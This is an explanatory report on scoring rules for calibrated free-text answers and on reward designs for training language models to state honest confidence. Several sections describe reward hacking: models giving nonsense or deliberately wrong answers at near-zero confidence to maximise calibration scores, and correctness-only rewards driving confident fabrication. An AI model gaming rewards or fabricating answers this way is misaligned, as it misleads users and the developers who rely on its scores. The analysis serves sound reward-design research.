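# Scoring rules for calibrated free-text answers

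## Scoring rules, and what changes when answers are not chosen from a list

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast by calculating a number from the stated probability and the actual outcome. Much of the method comes from meteorology, where forecasters have long put probabilities on rain, and developers of language models now use the same formulas to test and train their models. The useful rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. The classical theory assumes that someone else has fixed the possible outcomes in advance, such as rain or no rain, or options A to D on an exam. A language model answering in free text has no such list. It produces its own answer and a probability that this answer is right, and the classical rules can then give the best score to a useless answer.

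This problem appeared in the 2014 survey of the internet forum LessWrong, which 1,503 people took. The survey included ten general-knowledge questions, and respondents typed an answer to each, along with the probability that it was right. *2014 Survey Results* lists the questions and their answers, such as the largest bone in the body (femur), the Norse god called the All-Father (Odin) and the best-selling computer game (Minecraft). One reader then scored everybody with the logarithmic rule, defined below, under which a perfect score is 0 and all other scores are negative. Two people got perfect scores, one by typing "asdf" for every question at 0%, and the other by leaving nine questions blank at 0% and answering Odin at 100%.

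By the formula, neither did anything wrong. There is no Norse god called asdf, and the respondent had said as much.

### Proper scoring rules

Write p for the chance that an answer is right, as far as the person answering can tell, and q for the probability they state. If S(q, right) is the reward when the answer turns out right and S(q, wrong) the reward when it turns out wrong, the expected reward is

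p · S(q, right) + (1 − p) · S(q, wrong).

The rule is proper if, for every p, no report earns more on average than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less on average. A rule that gives everyone one point regardless of their report is therefore proper but not strictly proper. An influential review by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, states the same definition for any number of outcomes. The forecaster gives a probability for each outcome, and the expected reward must be highest when the whole set of probabilities matches the forecaster's beliefs. They trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least to Good in 1952. Most of the recent literature treats scores as losses to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), but in this report every score is a reward, so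 higher is better.

The most natural rule does not meet the definition. In *Scoring Rules*, their notes for a forecasting class, Zhang and Ding consider paying a forecaster who reports a probability q of snow q points if it snows and 1 − q points if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of snow is 60% and says so expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, but would expect 0.6 points by reporting 100%. The expected reward is a straight line in q, so it is highest at one end. Another set of teaching notes, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), states the same rule as a loss, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the best report is 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever it is below.

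Three rules that do work are common. The middle columns of the table give the reward for a single yes-or-no event, such as "this answer is right". The last column gives the reward when there are m possible outcomes with probabilities q₁ to qₘ and outcome i happens.

| Rule | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Reward with m listed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln q | ln(1 − q) | ln qᵢ |
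| Brier (quadratic) | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 2qᵢ − 1 − Σⱼ qⱼ² |
| Spherical | q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | qᵢ / √(Σⱼ qⱼ²) |

The Brier entry in the last column is the negative sum of squared errors over all the outcomes, multiplied out. With two outcomes, it is twice the single-event form because it counts the same error once for "yes" and once for "no". Doubling a reward doesn't move its peak, but the difference does confuse people when they compare Brier scores from different papers.

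That the Brier rule is strictly proper takes one line of algebra. The expected reward is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which multiplies out to −p + 2pq − q², and that is the same as

−p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero at q = p and negative everywhere else. The other term, −p(1 − p), is an honest forecaster's expected score, and it causes the problems discussed later.

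Zhang and Ding also show where the Brier and logarithmic formulas come from. Suppose the reward is f(q) after a right answer and f(1 − q) after a wrong one. For the expected reward to level off at q = p, the slope of f has to satisfy p · f′(p) = (1 − p) · f′(1 − p). Setting f′(x) = 1 − x makes both sides p(1 − p) and gives the Brier rule, up to a constant and a factor of two. Setting f′(x) = 1/x makes both sides 1 and gives the logarithm. There are infinitely many other solutions.

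The rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. On a yes-or-no event, the Brier reward never drops below −1. The logarithmic reward has no floor, so a forecaster who puts 0% on something that turns out to be true loses infinitely many points. In the quiz, someone with nine of the ten answers right had the lowest finite score, about −18 using base-10 logarithms. This person had apparently typed fractions instead of percentages, so a near-certain "1" was recorded as 1% and lost two points each time. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) uses both rules at once to train a model that chooses among listed options. The logarithmic part heavily penalizes confident errors, while the Brier part is bounded and takes the probability of every option into account.

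### Calibration, accuracy and the plain correctness reward

People who say they want honest probabilities often mean calibrated ones, which is a narrower requirement. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines calibration over the long run. For example, 80% of all the statements to which someone gives a probability of 0.8 should turn out true. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident.

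The usual measure for language models is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where bin m holds nₘ of the N answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use ten bins, which is common. Say a model gives 60 answers at 90%, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 50%, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.06.

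None of this measures knowledge. A forecaster who always states the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that ECE alone can mislead for the same reason, because a model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer scores well but gives no hint which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore tend to also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one.

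Averages can also make people look better calibrated than they are. In the LessWrong quiz, respondents' probabilities implied 4.79 right answers out of ten, and they got 4.40. These totals are close because people were too modest on the easy questions and far too sure on the hard ones, and the errors partly cancelled. On the question about the best-selling game, those who gave their answer a 50% probability were right 13% of the time, and those who gave it 100% were right 44% of the time.

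Accuracy has its own reward, and it is the one most reasoning models train on: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model, asked the same question over and over, gives answer j a fraction πⱼ of the time, and that answer has a chance pⱼ of being right. The expected reward is

Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ,

which is linear in the πⱼ, so the snow problem is back. Take three candidate answers with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. A model that gives them in those proportions expects 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345. A model that always gives the first expects 0.40. Nothing in the argument needs the favourite to be any good. At a 3% chance the model still earns 0.03 on average by answering, against nothing for "I don't know". And since the reward takes no account of stated confidence, an admission of doubt earns nothing extra. The best policy is to give the likeliest answer every time, flatly, which for obscure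 questions amounts to a policy of fabrication (a specific answer with little behind it and no sign of doubt). Damani and colleagues make the same complaint about this reward, that it treats a lucky guess like real knowledge and an abstention like an error.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that such training optimises accuracy rather than a proper score, and should leave a model overconfident. But Gneiting and Raftery list the zero-one score, which rewards a forecaster when the outcome it called likeliest comes true, as proper, though not strictly. Putting 51% or 99% on the same option earns the same score, so there is no incentive either to exaggerate confidence or to report it honestly. Training pushes the model towards overconfidence when its probabilities are how often it gives each answer, because moving any probability onto the likeliest answer then raises the expected reward.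 If the probability is instead a number written next to the answer, the correctness reward does not depend on that number.

### What free text changes

A proper scoring rule is the obvious repair when answers come from a fixed list of options. Lichtenstein and colleagues classified the experiments of their day by type of question, and the first type they listed had no options. Asked "What is absinthe?", the subject writes an answer and then a probability from 0 to 1. Chatbots ordinarily face questions of this type, but Lichtenstein and colleagues could find only one earlier study of calibration on them, by Adams in 1957.

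To begin with, nobody can write out the possible outcomes. The formulas in the last column of the table need a probability for each of them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, train models on questions such as which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in by a given date. Thousands of companies are possible, and the right one may never have crossed the forecaster's mind. Damani and colleagues call it generally impractical to list and score all possible answers, particularly for models that reason at length before each one, and they mostly settle for one answer with one number. (Stopping partway down the list creates difficulties of its own.)

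Free-text answers can also word the same answer differently. Chandak and colleagues have to count "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as one answer, so they use a second language model to judge which answers match. A cruder judge can change the result completely. Gan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions and marked its answers in two ways. Its score barely changed when answers had to match the reference exactly, going from 32.5% to 32.2%, but it rose from 37.0% to 52.1% when a language model judged them by meaning. The trained model had learned to add words, as in "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference answer was "Dr. Socrates". The same problem appeared on a small scale in the LessWrong quiz, where several of the "wrong" answers given at 100% confidence were spelling mistakes such as "Oden". Under the logarithmic rule, a strict marker gives each of these an infinite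 penalty.

The most damaging change is that the respondent picks the event being scored. A weather forecaster doesn't choose whether the question is about rain, but someone answering in free text writes an answer and then gives the probability that it is right. Properness applies only to different reports on the same event. It guarantees that a respondent who has written "Odin" does best by stating their real confidence in Odin, but not that writing "Odin" was better than writing "asdf".

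This last problem can also arise without free text. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, includes multiple-choice questions but records only the selected option and the agent's confidence in it. It scores these with the two-outcome Brier formula, which is described there as a reduced version of the full rule. An agent could get a perfect Brier score by selecting an option it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence, although the benchmark also reports accuracy, which would expose the trick. Free text makes the trick easier because an agent can always write gibberish, whereas a four-option question may not include an option that is clearly wrong.

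### The exploit in numbers

Suppose a player is 50% sure of an answer and says so. Whether the answer is right or wrong, the Brier rule gives −0.25, the logarithmic rule gives ln 0.5 (about −0.693), and the spherical rule gives 0.5/√0.5 (about 0.707). Typing nonsense and stating 0% scores 0, 0 and 1, the maximum under each rule. The table shows the expected reward for honesty at some other levels of confidence.

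| What the player does | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, known for certain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% sure, says 90% | −0.09 | −0.325 | 0.906 |
| 50% sure, says 50% | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.707 |
| 20% sure, says 20% | −0.16 | −0.500 | 0.825 |
| Nonsense, says 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even a player who is 90% sure of an answer would do better on average to write gibberish instead. A less likely but plausible answer can also beat the best guess, because the expected score is lowest at middling probabilities. If the best guess has a 50% chance of being right and the runner-up has a 20% chance, the player does better to write the runner-up, and nobody reading the answer sheet would suspect it.

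Switching to another symmetric, strictly proper rule won't help. Let G(p) be the reward that an honest player expects when their answer has chance p of being right. Gneiting and Raftery prove, under some technical conditions, that a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, which means that between any two points on its curve, the curve lies below the straight line joining them. All three rules treat right and wrong symmetrically, so an answer that is certain to be wrong gets the same reward as one that is certain to be right, and G(0) = G(1). Strict convexity then makes G lower everywhere in between. Every symmetric, strictly proper rule therefore gives an honest player a higher expected reward for an answer they know is wrong than for any answer they are unsure of. A solution has to reward being right more than being wrong, in addition to rewarding calibration.

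An older piece of bookkeeping shows where the knowledge goes missing. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a way, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, of splitting the average Brier score into parts. If c is the share of questions a person gets right, then as a reward it reads

average Brier reward = −c(1 − c) − (calibration gap) + (resolution).

The calibration gap is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the share of right answers given at that probability. Resolution is how widely those shares spread around c. For questions with two options, where people pick the likelier one and state at least 50%, Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling the first term "knowledge". The name fits there because the term gets closer to zero as someone gets better at picking. In free text c can fall below one half, and when it does, the term improves as the player gets worse.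 It is about −0.246 for a respondent with the quiz's average of 44% right, but zero for the respondent who typed "asdf", whose calibration gap and resolution are also zero.

### Two scores or one

Some LessWrong readers hold calibration trivia nights, where players write an answer and a percentage and the organiser applies the Brier rule. One organiser complains that at every event somebody points out that a player can get the best calibration score in the room by writing "I don't know" or random letters and putting 0.0001% on it. The organiser replies that this impresses nobody, because the scoreboard also shows the number of correct answers, and a player with near-perfect calibration and 0 out of 30 either knew nothing or pretended to know nothing. A player who has no idea should put a wrong answer at about 0%. The organiser deliberately keeps the two scores separate, because any combined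 score would set how much calibration a right answer is worth, and players could exploit that in less obvious ways than writing random letters.

Critics reply that if a nonsense answer given with 0% confidence wins, the score is broken, and the organiser should fix it rather than blame the players. Judging from the table above, I think their better argument concerns players who aren't trying to exploit the score.

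Someone who thinks hard and finds a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.21, while someone who gives up at once has an expected score of 0, so people learn from the scoring to stop thinking. A player who swaps an uncertain guess for one that is almost surely wrong also gets fewer answers right, but on a scoreboard this looks the same as not knowing the answers.

The repairs they suggest are harder to get right than they sound. Turning every question into a true-or-false statement works, but it gives up free text. One group added points for right answers and subtracted them for wrong ones, in proportion to the stated probability, and correctly suspected that this wasn't proper. The expected reward is q(2p − 1), which is again linear in q, so anyone more than 50% sure should say 100%. Another proposal awards 2q for a right answer and subtracts q² for a wrong one.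 Its expected reward, 2pq − (1 − p)q², peaks at q = p/(1 − p), so a player who is 25% sure should say 33% and a player who is 50% sure should say 100%. Subtracting q² for right answers too would have made the rule proper.

For a trivia night the organiser's two columns are probably good enough, because people can read them and judge for themselves a player with no correct answers. Training a language model, however, adjusts it to raise a single number, so whoever designs the reward has to decide how to weigh correctness against calibration. If that number is only a calibration score, the best policy is to give a deliberately wrong answer, or none, with near-zero confidence. This is called confidence reward hacking, and models learn it when the reward allows it. Damani and colleagues consider the same danger for their proposed reward, which adds a Brier score to the correctness reward, and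 prove that the answer most likely to be correct still earns the highest expected reward.

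## Scoring the whole distribution of answers a model would give

Typing "asdf" at 0% confidence scores well because the respondent chooses which event is scored. Scoring every answer the model might have given removes that choice. A language model asked for the capital of Australia a hundred times might answer Canberra 70 times, Sydney 25 times and Melbourne 5 times. These shares, its sampled distribution, are a forecast over many outcomes, so the classical scoring rules apply to them, with the reference answer as the outcome. A model that always answers "asdf" has put 100% on an answer that is never right, so it gets the worst possible Brier score. Scattering its answers over thousands of nonsense words would score better, but still worse than giving each answer with a frequency equal to the model's probability that it is right.

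The model doesn't state a confidence, so it can't misstate one. Pretraining also gives it extensive training in this kind of forecasting, because a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text, and the logarithmic rule scores every prediction.

There is good evidence that honest probabilities for tokens often add up to honest probabilities for answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each of many trivia and maths questions, grouped the answers that meant the same, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 of these evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly every test where they answered directly, and the smallest did about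 as well as the largest.

Their explanation is that pretraining already makes the simple changes that would improve a model's logarithmic score. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers fall in one group, that group is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every text in the group would then improve the score, so training should already have done it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no change of this kind would improve its score. They have only weaker proofs, along with the experiments, to support the claim that training finds these changes. The argument also assumes that the model must be able to predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among the groups. A model that works through a maths problem step by step usually can't do this, and calibration failed in that case. Base models that reasoned first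 were underconfident on maths, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

Training after pretraining can also make a model less calibrated. Of three versions of one Mistral model, the base model and a version trained on example answers with the logarithmic rule were fairly well calibrated. The third, trained further on comparisons between answers and without that rule, was not. The best argument for scoring the whole distribution is that pretraining produces roughly calibrated probabilities, and a proper scoring rule in later training might preserve them.

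### Why the logarithmic rule is the easy one

Scoring a distribution normally requires knowing the probability of every possible answer, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token texts. If π(x) is the probability that the model produces text x, and y is the reference answer, the logarithmic reward is ln π(y), which depends only on the probability of the reference answer. The model writes one token at a time, so ln π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y, all of which can be computed in a single pass over y. The Brier and spherical rules also need Σₓ π(x)², a sum over all 10⁴⁵ texts.

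Statisticians call a rule local if it depends only on the probability of the outcome that happened. Suppose such a rule pays s(qᵢ) when outcome i happens. For honesty to be the best policy, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must not raise the expected reward, so pᵢ · s′(pᵢ) has to be the same for every outcome. In the yes-or-no case this condition connected only p and 1 − p, and it had infinitely many solutions. With three or more outcomes, any two probabilities that add up to less than 1 can occur in the same forecast. So x · s′(x) has to be one constant for all x, and only a multiple of the logarithm has that slope. The general theorem dates from 1979 and is due to Bernardo, as Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recount. Every rule that is both proper and local has the form

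S = A · ln qᵢ + B(i),

where A is a constant and B(i) may depend on the outcome but not on the forecast.

This leaves language models with the logarithmic score, the only common scoring rule with no lower bound. Bounded rules are therefore attractive if one can avoid summing over all possible answers.

### Avoiding the sum

Shao and colleagues avoided summing over every possible text by scoring one token at a time. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the sum has tens of thousands of terms and is easy to calculate. They add up the Brier or spherical rewards over all positions. A model that gets every token probability right also gets their products right, so the total is still strictly proper for whole texts. This total differs from the score of the text as a whole, except under the logarithmic rule.

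Translation and summarisation models trained from scratch learned fastest and performed best with the logarithmic rule, followed by the spherical rule and then the Brier rule. Switching from the logarithmic rule to one of the other two late in training worked better than keeping it throughout. On English-to-German translation, the switch raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier rule and to 28.07 with the spherical rule. When an existing model, LLaMA-7B, was trained to follow instructions, its average BLEU over four translation tasks was 17.6 with the logarithmic rule and 20.9 with the Brier rule.

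BLEU grades only the one translation that the system outputs, so this is weak evidence that the probabilities became more accurate. In the English-to-German experiment, the Brier and spherical scores improved, but the logarithmic score fell sharply. All three rules have the same ideal forecast, but when a model can't reach it, improving the score under one rule can worsen it under another.

Another method needs no probabilities at all, only samples. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, built a model that predicts several tokens at once as a list of numbers and never calculates the probability of a text. To evaluate it, they draw two independent samples x₁ and x₂ and calculate

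1[x₁ = y] + 1[x₂ = y] − 1[x₁ = x₂],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each of the first two terms is 1 with probability π(y). The samples match if both are the same text x, which has probability π(x)² for each x, so the last term has the average Σₓ π(x)². The expected value is therefore

2π(y) − Σₓ π(x)²,

exactly the Brier reward for many outcomes without its constant −1. The enormous sum has become the chance that a model repeats itself.

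The model gets 1 point if at least one of its two samples is right, loses 1 if both give the same wrong answer, and gets 0 if they give two different wrong answers. In the earlier example, three candidate answers have chances of 40%, 35% and 25% of being right. A model that gives them in those proportions expects 0.345 points. If a model always gives the first answer, each sample is more likely to be right, but both samples repeat the same mistake in the other 60% of cases, so it expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points.

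BrierLM, the metric built on this estimator, applies it to runs of one, two, three and four tokens and takes the geometric mean. On ordinary language models, where both measures are available, it closely tracked the logarithmic loss (correlation −0.966, negative because a lower loss is better). Exact matching limits the method to short runs. Two samples of a whole paragraph would almost never match each other or the reference, so the score would almost always be 0, regardless of the probabilities the model assigned.

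### Correctness minus the model's own probability

Reinforcement learning offers a third option. The model samples an answer a, receives a reward r(a), and training adjusts its log-probability for that answer in proportion to the reward. The average adjustment is Σₐ π(a) · r(a) · ∇ln π(a), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Let c(a) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and set the reward to c(a) − π(a). Because π(a) · ∇ln π(a) is just ∇π(a), the average adjustment becomes

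Σₐ (c(a) − π(a)) · ∇π(a) = −½ ∇ Σₐ (π(a) − c(a))².

The right-hand side is half the gradient of the Brier reward. The plain correctness reward trains the model to put all its probability on the most likely answer, and subtracting the model's own probability for the answer it gives therefore makes the reward proper. A right answer that the model already gives 95% of the time gets a reward of 0.05, and a wrong answer that it gives 95% of the time gets −0.95.

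*Narrow Decision Models* presents this derivation for listed options and recommends applying the Brier rule directly whenever the right option is known, since that has the same optimum and no sampling noise. The sampled version is more useful in free text, because it needs the probability of only one answer. But the derivation is about average rewards, and many training recipes rescale rewards. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) examined a related recipe for biomedical questions with listed options, in which the trainer divides proper-score rewards by their standard deviation. This inflated the noisy part of the update by a factor of 3.6 to 15, and accuracy ended up 2.5 to 3 points below ordinary training with the logarithmic rule. An unbiased version recovered most of the lost accuracy.

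### Rewarding reasoning by the probability of a reference answer

Several groups now train models to reason without checking their answers. They let the model write its reasoning z, insert the reference answer y after it, and reward the reasoning according to the probability the model assigns to y. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), the reward is that probability, π(y | z). This is the chance that a sampled answer would match y, so the reward is a less noisy version of the correctness reward and likewise favors certainty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the log-probability, ln π(y | z), which is the strictly proper logarithmic rule.

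The table shows their results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on a standard set of maths problems. "Greedy" means taking the most likely token at each step. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference answers, and a perfect score is 1.

| Reward | Greedy answers right | Sampled answers right | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
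| Log-probability of the reference answer | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |

All three models score about equally well when they give their most probable answer. Under random sampling, the model trained with the log-probability reward drops by more than 12 points, while the one trained with the correctness reward hardly changes. This would be expected if the logarithmic rule had preserved the model's uncertainty, because sampling from a calibrated distribution sometimes produces the second-best answer. The log-probability model's much lower perplexity supports this interpretation. When that model is wrong, it has usually still assigned some probability to the right answer.

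The reward elicits the probability that the reference answer is a given exact text. If the references come from people who often write Sydney, the model does best by answering Sydney often. Pretraining likewise rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true.

Some versions of the reward also divide the log-probability by the number of tokens in the reference answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe this as weighting questions differently, which is right as long as each question has one settled answer. But if a one-token answer and a four-token answer are equally likely by the model's own estimate, it maximizes its expected reward by giving the short one 80% and the long one 20%. The rule is no longer proper, because the divisor makes A in Bernardo's formula depend on the outcome.

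Reasoning also raises the question of which distribution to score. A model may talk itself into answer A in one attempt and answer B in the next. Over many attempts its answers split evenly, which may match the evidence perfectly, yet in each attempt it was certain. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, point out that for the Brier rule

score of the average = average score + average squared distance from the average,

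so scoring the average pays the attempts for disagreeing with each other. They score the distribution after each attempt separately, and tested this on four small models with exam questions that list up to ten options. If a user accepts the most confident answers until 20% of them are wrong, these models could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions than models trained for correctness. The log-probability reward also scores one attempt at a time. The two-sample estimator scores the average if the model reasons afresh for each sample, and so does any other method that compares final answers from separate attempts.

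The log-probability reward has a different problem with long answers, where it can train the model to nearly stop reasoning. On mathematical proofs, the Qwen model's reasoning shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, and its perplexity then matched that of a model trained to write the proof without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer reasoning was correlated with a lower probability for the reference proof, so the reward initially favoured shorter reasoning. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. The plain probability reward taught the model nothing on these proofs, because the chance of producing a particular proof word for word is practically zero.

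### One answer in many wordings

All these methods treat "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different outcomes. If the model divides its probability between ten wordings, each can have a low probability even when the model is sure of the answer. *RLPR* (2025) reports that the likelihood of a whole reference answer is too sensitive to synonyms, so it uses the average probability of the answer's tokens as the reward instead. One unexpected word then lowers the reward much less. But this reward is again linear in the probabilities, so the best policy is to put all the probability at each position on the most likely token.

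Wording can also break a reward that looks proper. Suppose a judge accepts any wording, and the model is 60% confident in Canberra and 40% in Sydney. If Canberra has two wordings and Sydney only one, a reward of correctness minus the probability of the exact text is highest when the model gives each Canberra wording 40% and Sydney 20%, so Canberra gets 80% in total. If Canberra has five wordings, it gets 100%, and the model's answers no longer reflect its uncertainty.

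The repair is to group answers by meaning before counting them. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, does this in a few steps. Sample K answers, have a judge put those that mean the same into one group, and let πₘ be the share of answers in group m. The semantic entropy is

SE = −Σₘ πₘ · ln πₘ.

Semantic entropy is zero if all answers mean the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread over more meanings. Ten answers, eight meaning Canberra and two meaning Sydney, have a semantic entropy of 0.50 even if all ten are worded differently. Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty, but it isn't a scoring rule because it doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has zero entropy.

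### Calibration with Semantic Reward

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train models so that agreement between samples indicates correctness. They prefer this to asking for a stated confidence, which they consider unstable. Their example is a Llama model trained with RLCR, the combined reward of Damani and colleagues from the previous section. For one fixed answer, this model gave substantial probability to several different confidence values, and its stated confidence varied widely across responses with the same meaning. A user who sees only one of these values gets a partly random reading, even if the values are right on average.

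Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), samples eight answers to each training question. Let Q be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let a be the share of the other seven that agree with it. The calibration term, in the scaled form they use for training, is

Q · a + (1 − Q) · (1 − a).

A right answer earns more when more of the other answers agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more when fewer do. The total reward is the ordinary correctness reward plus this term multiplied by a weight λ.

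The calibration term is not proper. If the model gives answer i a share πᵢ of the time, and that answer has a chance pᵢ of being right, the term has the expected value

Σᵢ πᵢ · [pᵢπᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − πᵢ)].

Always giving the same answer, with probability p of being correct, earns p. Giving a different nonsense answer every time earns 1, the maximum, because all the answers are wrong and none agree. On its own, the term therefore scores scattered nonsense higher than any answer that is less than certain. The table shows the effect of adding the correctness reward with equal weight (λ = 1) for a model that assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two answers, and for one that assigns 40%, 35% and 25% to three.

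| What the model does | 60/40: calibration term | 60/40: total | 40/35/25: calibration term | 40/35/25: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the likeliest answer | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gives answers in proportion to its beliefs | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.555 | 0.90 |
| Scatters over nonsense | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, the total simplifies to 1 + Σᵢ πᵢ²(2pᵢ − 1). The best policy is therefore to give the same answer every time if its chance of being right is above 50%, and otherwise to spread responses over unlikely answers. Giving answers in proportion to their chances of being right is never the best policy unless the model is already certain. During training, λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2, which raises the chance above which repeating one answer scores better than spreading responses, λ/(1 + λ), from 44% to 55%.

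Yu and colleagues justify the correctness reward similarly. They prove that when most answers are wrong, the calibration term is highest for answers that all disagree, and that it does not directly reward switching to a right answer. When they trained with the calibration term alone, accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples.

A proper reward would need no extra samples. One could reward each answer with its correctness minus the share of the other samples that agree with it. That share is an unbiased estimate of how often the model gives an answer with that meaning, so the average update would follow the Brier gradient derived above, with meanings in place of texts.

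This reward helped in practice even though it is improper. Yu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the question set HotpotQA, then tested them on new HotpotQA questions and on TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open. They turn semantic entropy (SE) into a confidence with the formula e^(−SE). The table gives the averages over all four sets, as ECE / AUROC. Rewarding Doubt is another method that trains stated confidence.

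| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.206 / 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.133 / 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.184 / 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

CSR has the best average in every column, and its average accuracy stays within 2 percentage points of the model trained for correctness alone. Much of Llama's improvement is on HotpotQA, the set it trained on, where its ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.098. Its ECE fell only from 0.077 to 0.067 on TriviaQA, from 0.200 to 0.157 on MS MARCO and from 0.119 to 0.110 on NQ-Open. Qwen's ECE fell more evenly, by roughly half or more on all four sets.

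The comparison with stated confidence is less even than it looks in the table. CSR's confidence comes from 16 samples per question, while RLCR and Rewarding Doubt use one greedy answer each. CSR's AUROC also counts a question as right only if at least half the samples are right. Since right samples agree with each other, high agreement and correctness partly go together by definition. CSR's clear lead over the first two rows of the table is better evidence that the training works, because those rows use the same procedure as CSR.

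A smaller problem is that the confidence formula makes a perfectly honest distribution look slightly underconfident. If an honest model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the formula gives a confidence of 0.61, but the model's sampled answers are right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A low ECE on this measure is therefore not quite the same as honesty.

Calculating the confidence also takes a lot of compute, because with 16 samples the judge has to compare 120 pairs of answers per question. Yu and colleagues found that a count of shared words could replace the judge with little change in the average ECE. But on MS MARCO, where answers are full sentences, the AUROC dropped by more than 0.13 for two of the three models.

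The main drawback for ordinary users is that someone who asks once sees only one sample and can't tell whether other samples would agree with it. If the model has learned to give widely varying answers to questions it can't answer reliably, that sample is a fabrication, and probably less plausible than the model's best guess. The software around the model can take more samples and withhold answers with low agreement, but the model itself never learns to reply "I don't know".

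## Penalising wrong answers and letting the model decline

A model can learn to reply "I don't know" if that reply scores better than a bad guess. On most tests it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why finished models still fabricate answers, and that tests should carry a stated penalty for wrong answers. They revised the argument and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

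### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. The texts it learned from usually give a date, so a calibrated base model spreads its probability over the calendar and writes one of the dates. They prove, for a simplified setting, that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

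Later training could still teach the model to decline these questions. But developers choose between models by their scores on well-known tests, most of which work like the correctness reward, so guessing scores better than declining. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

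The *Nature* paper shows the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

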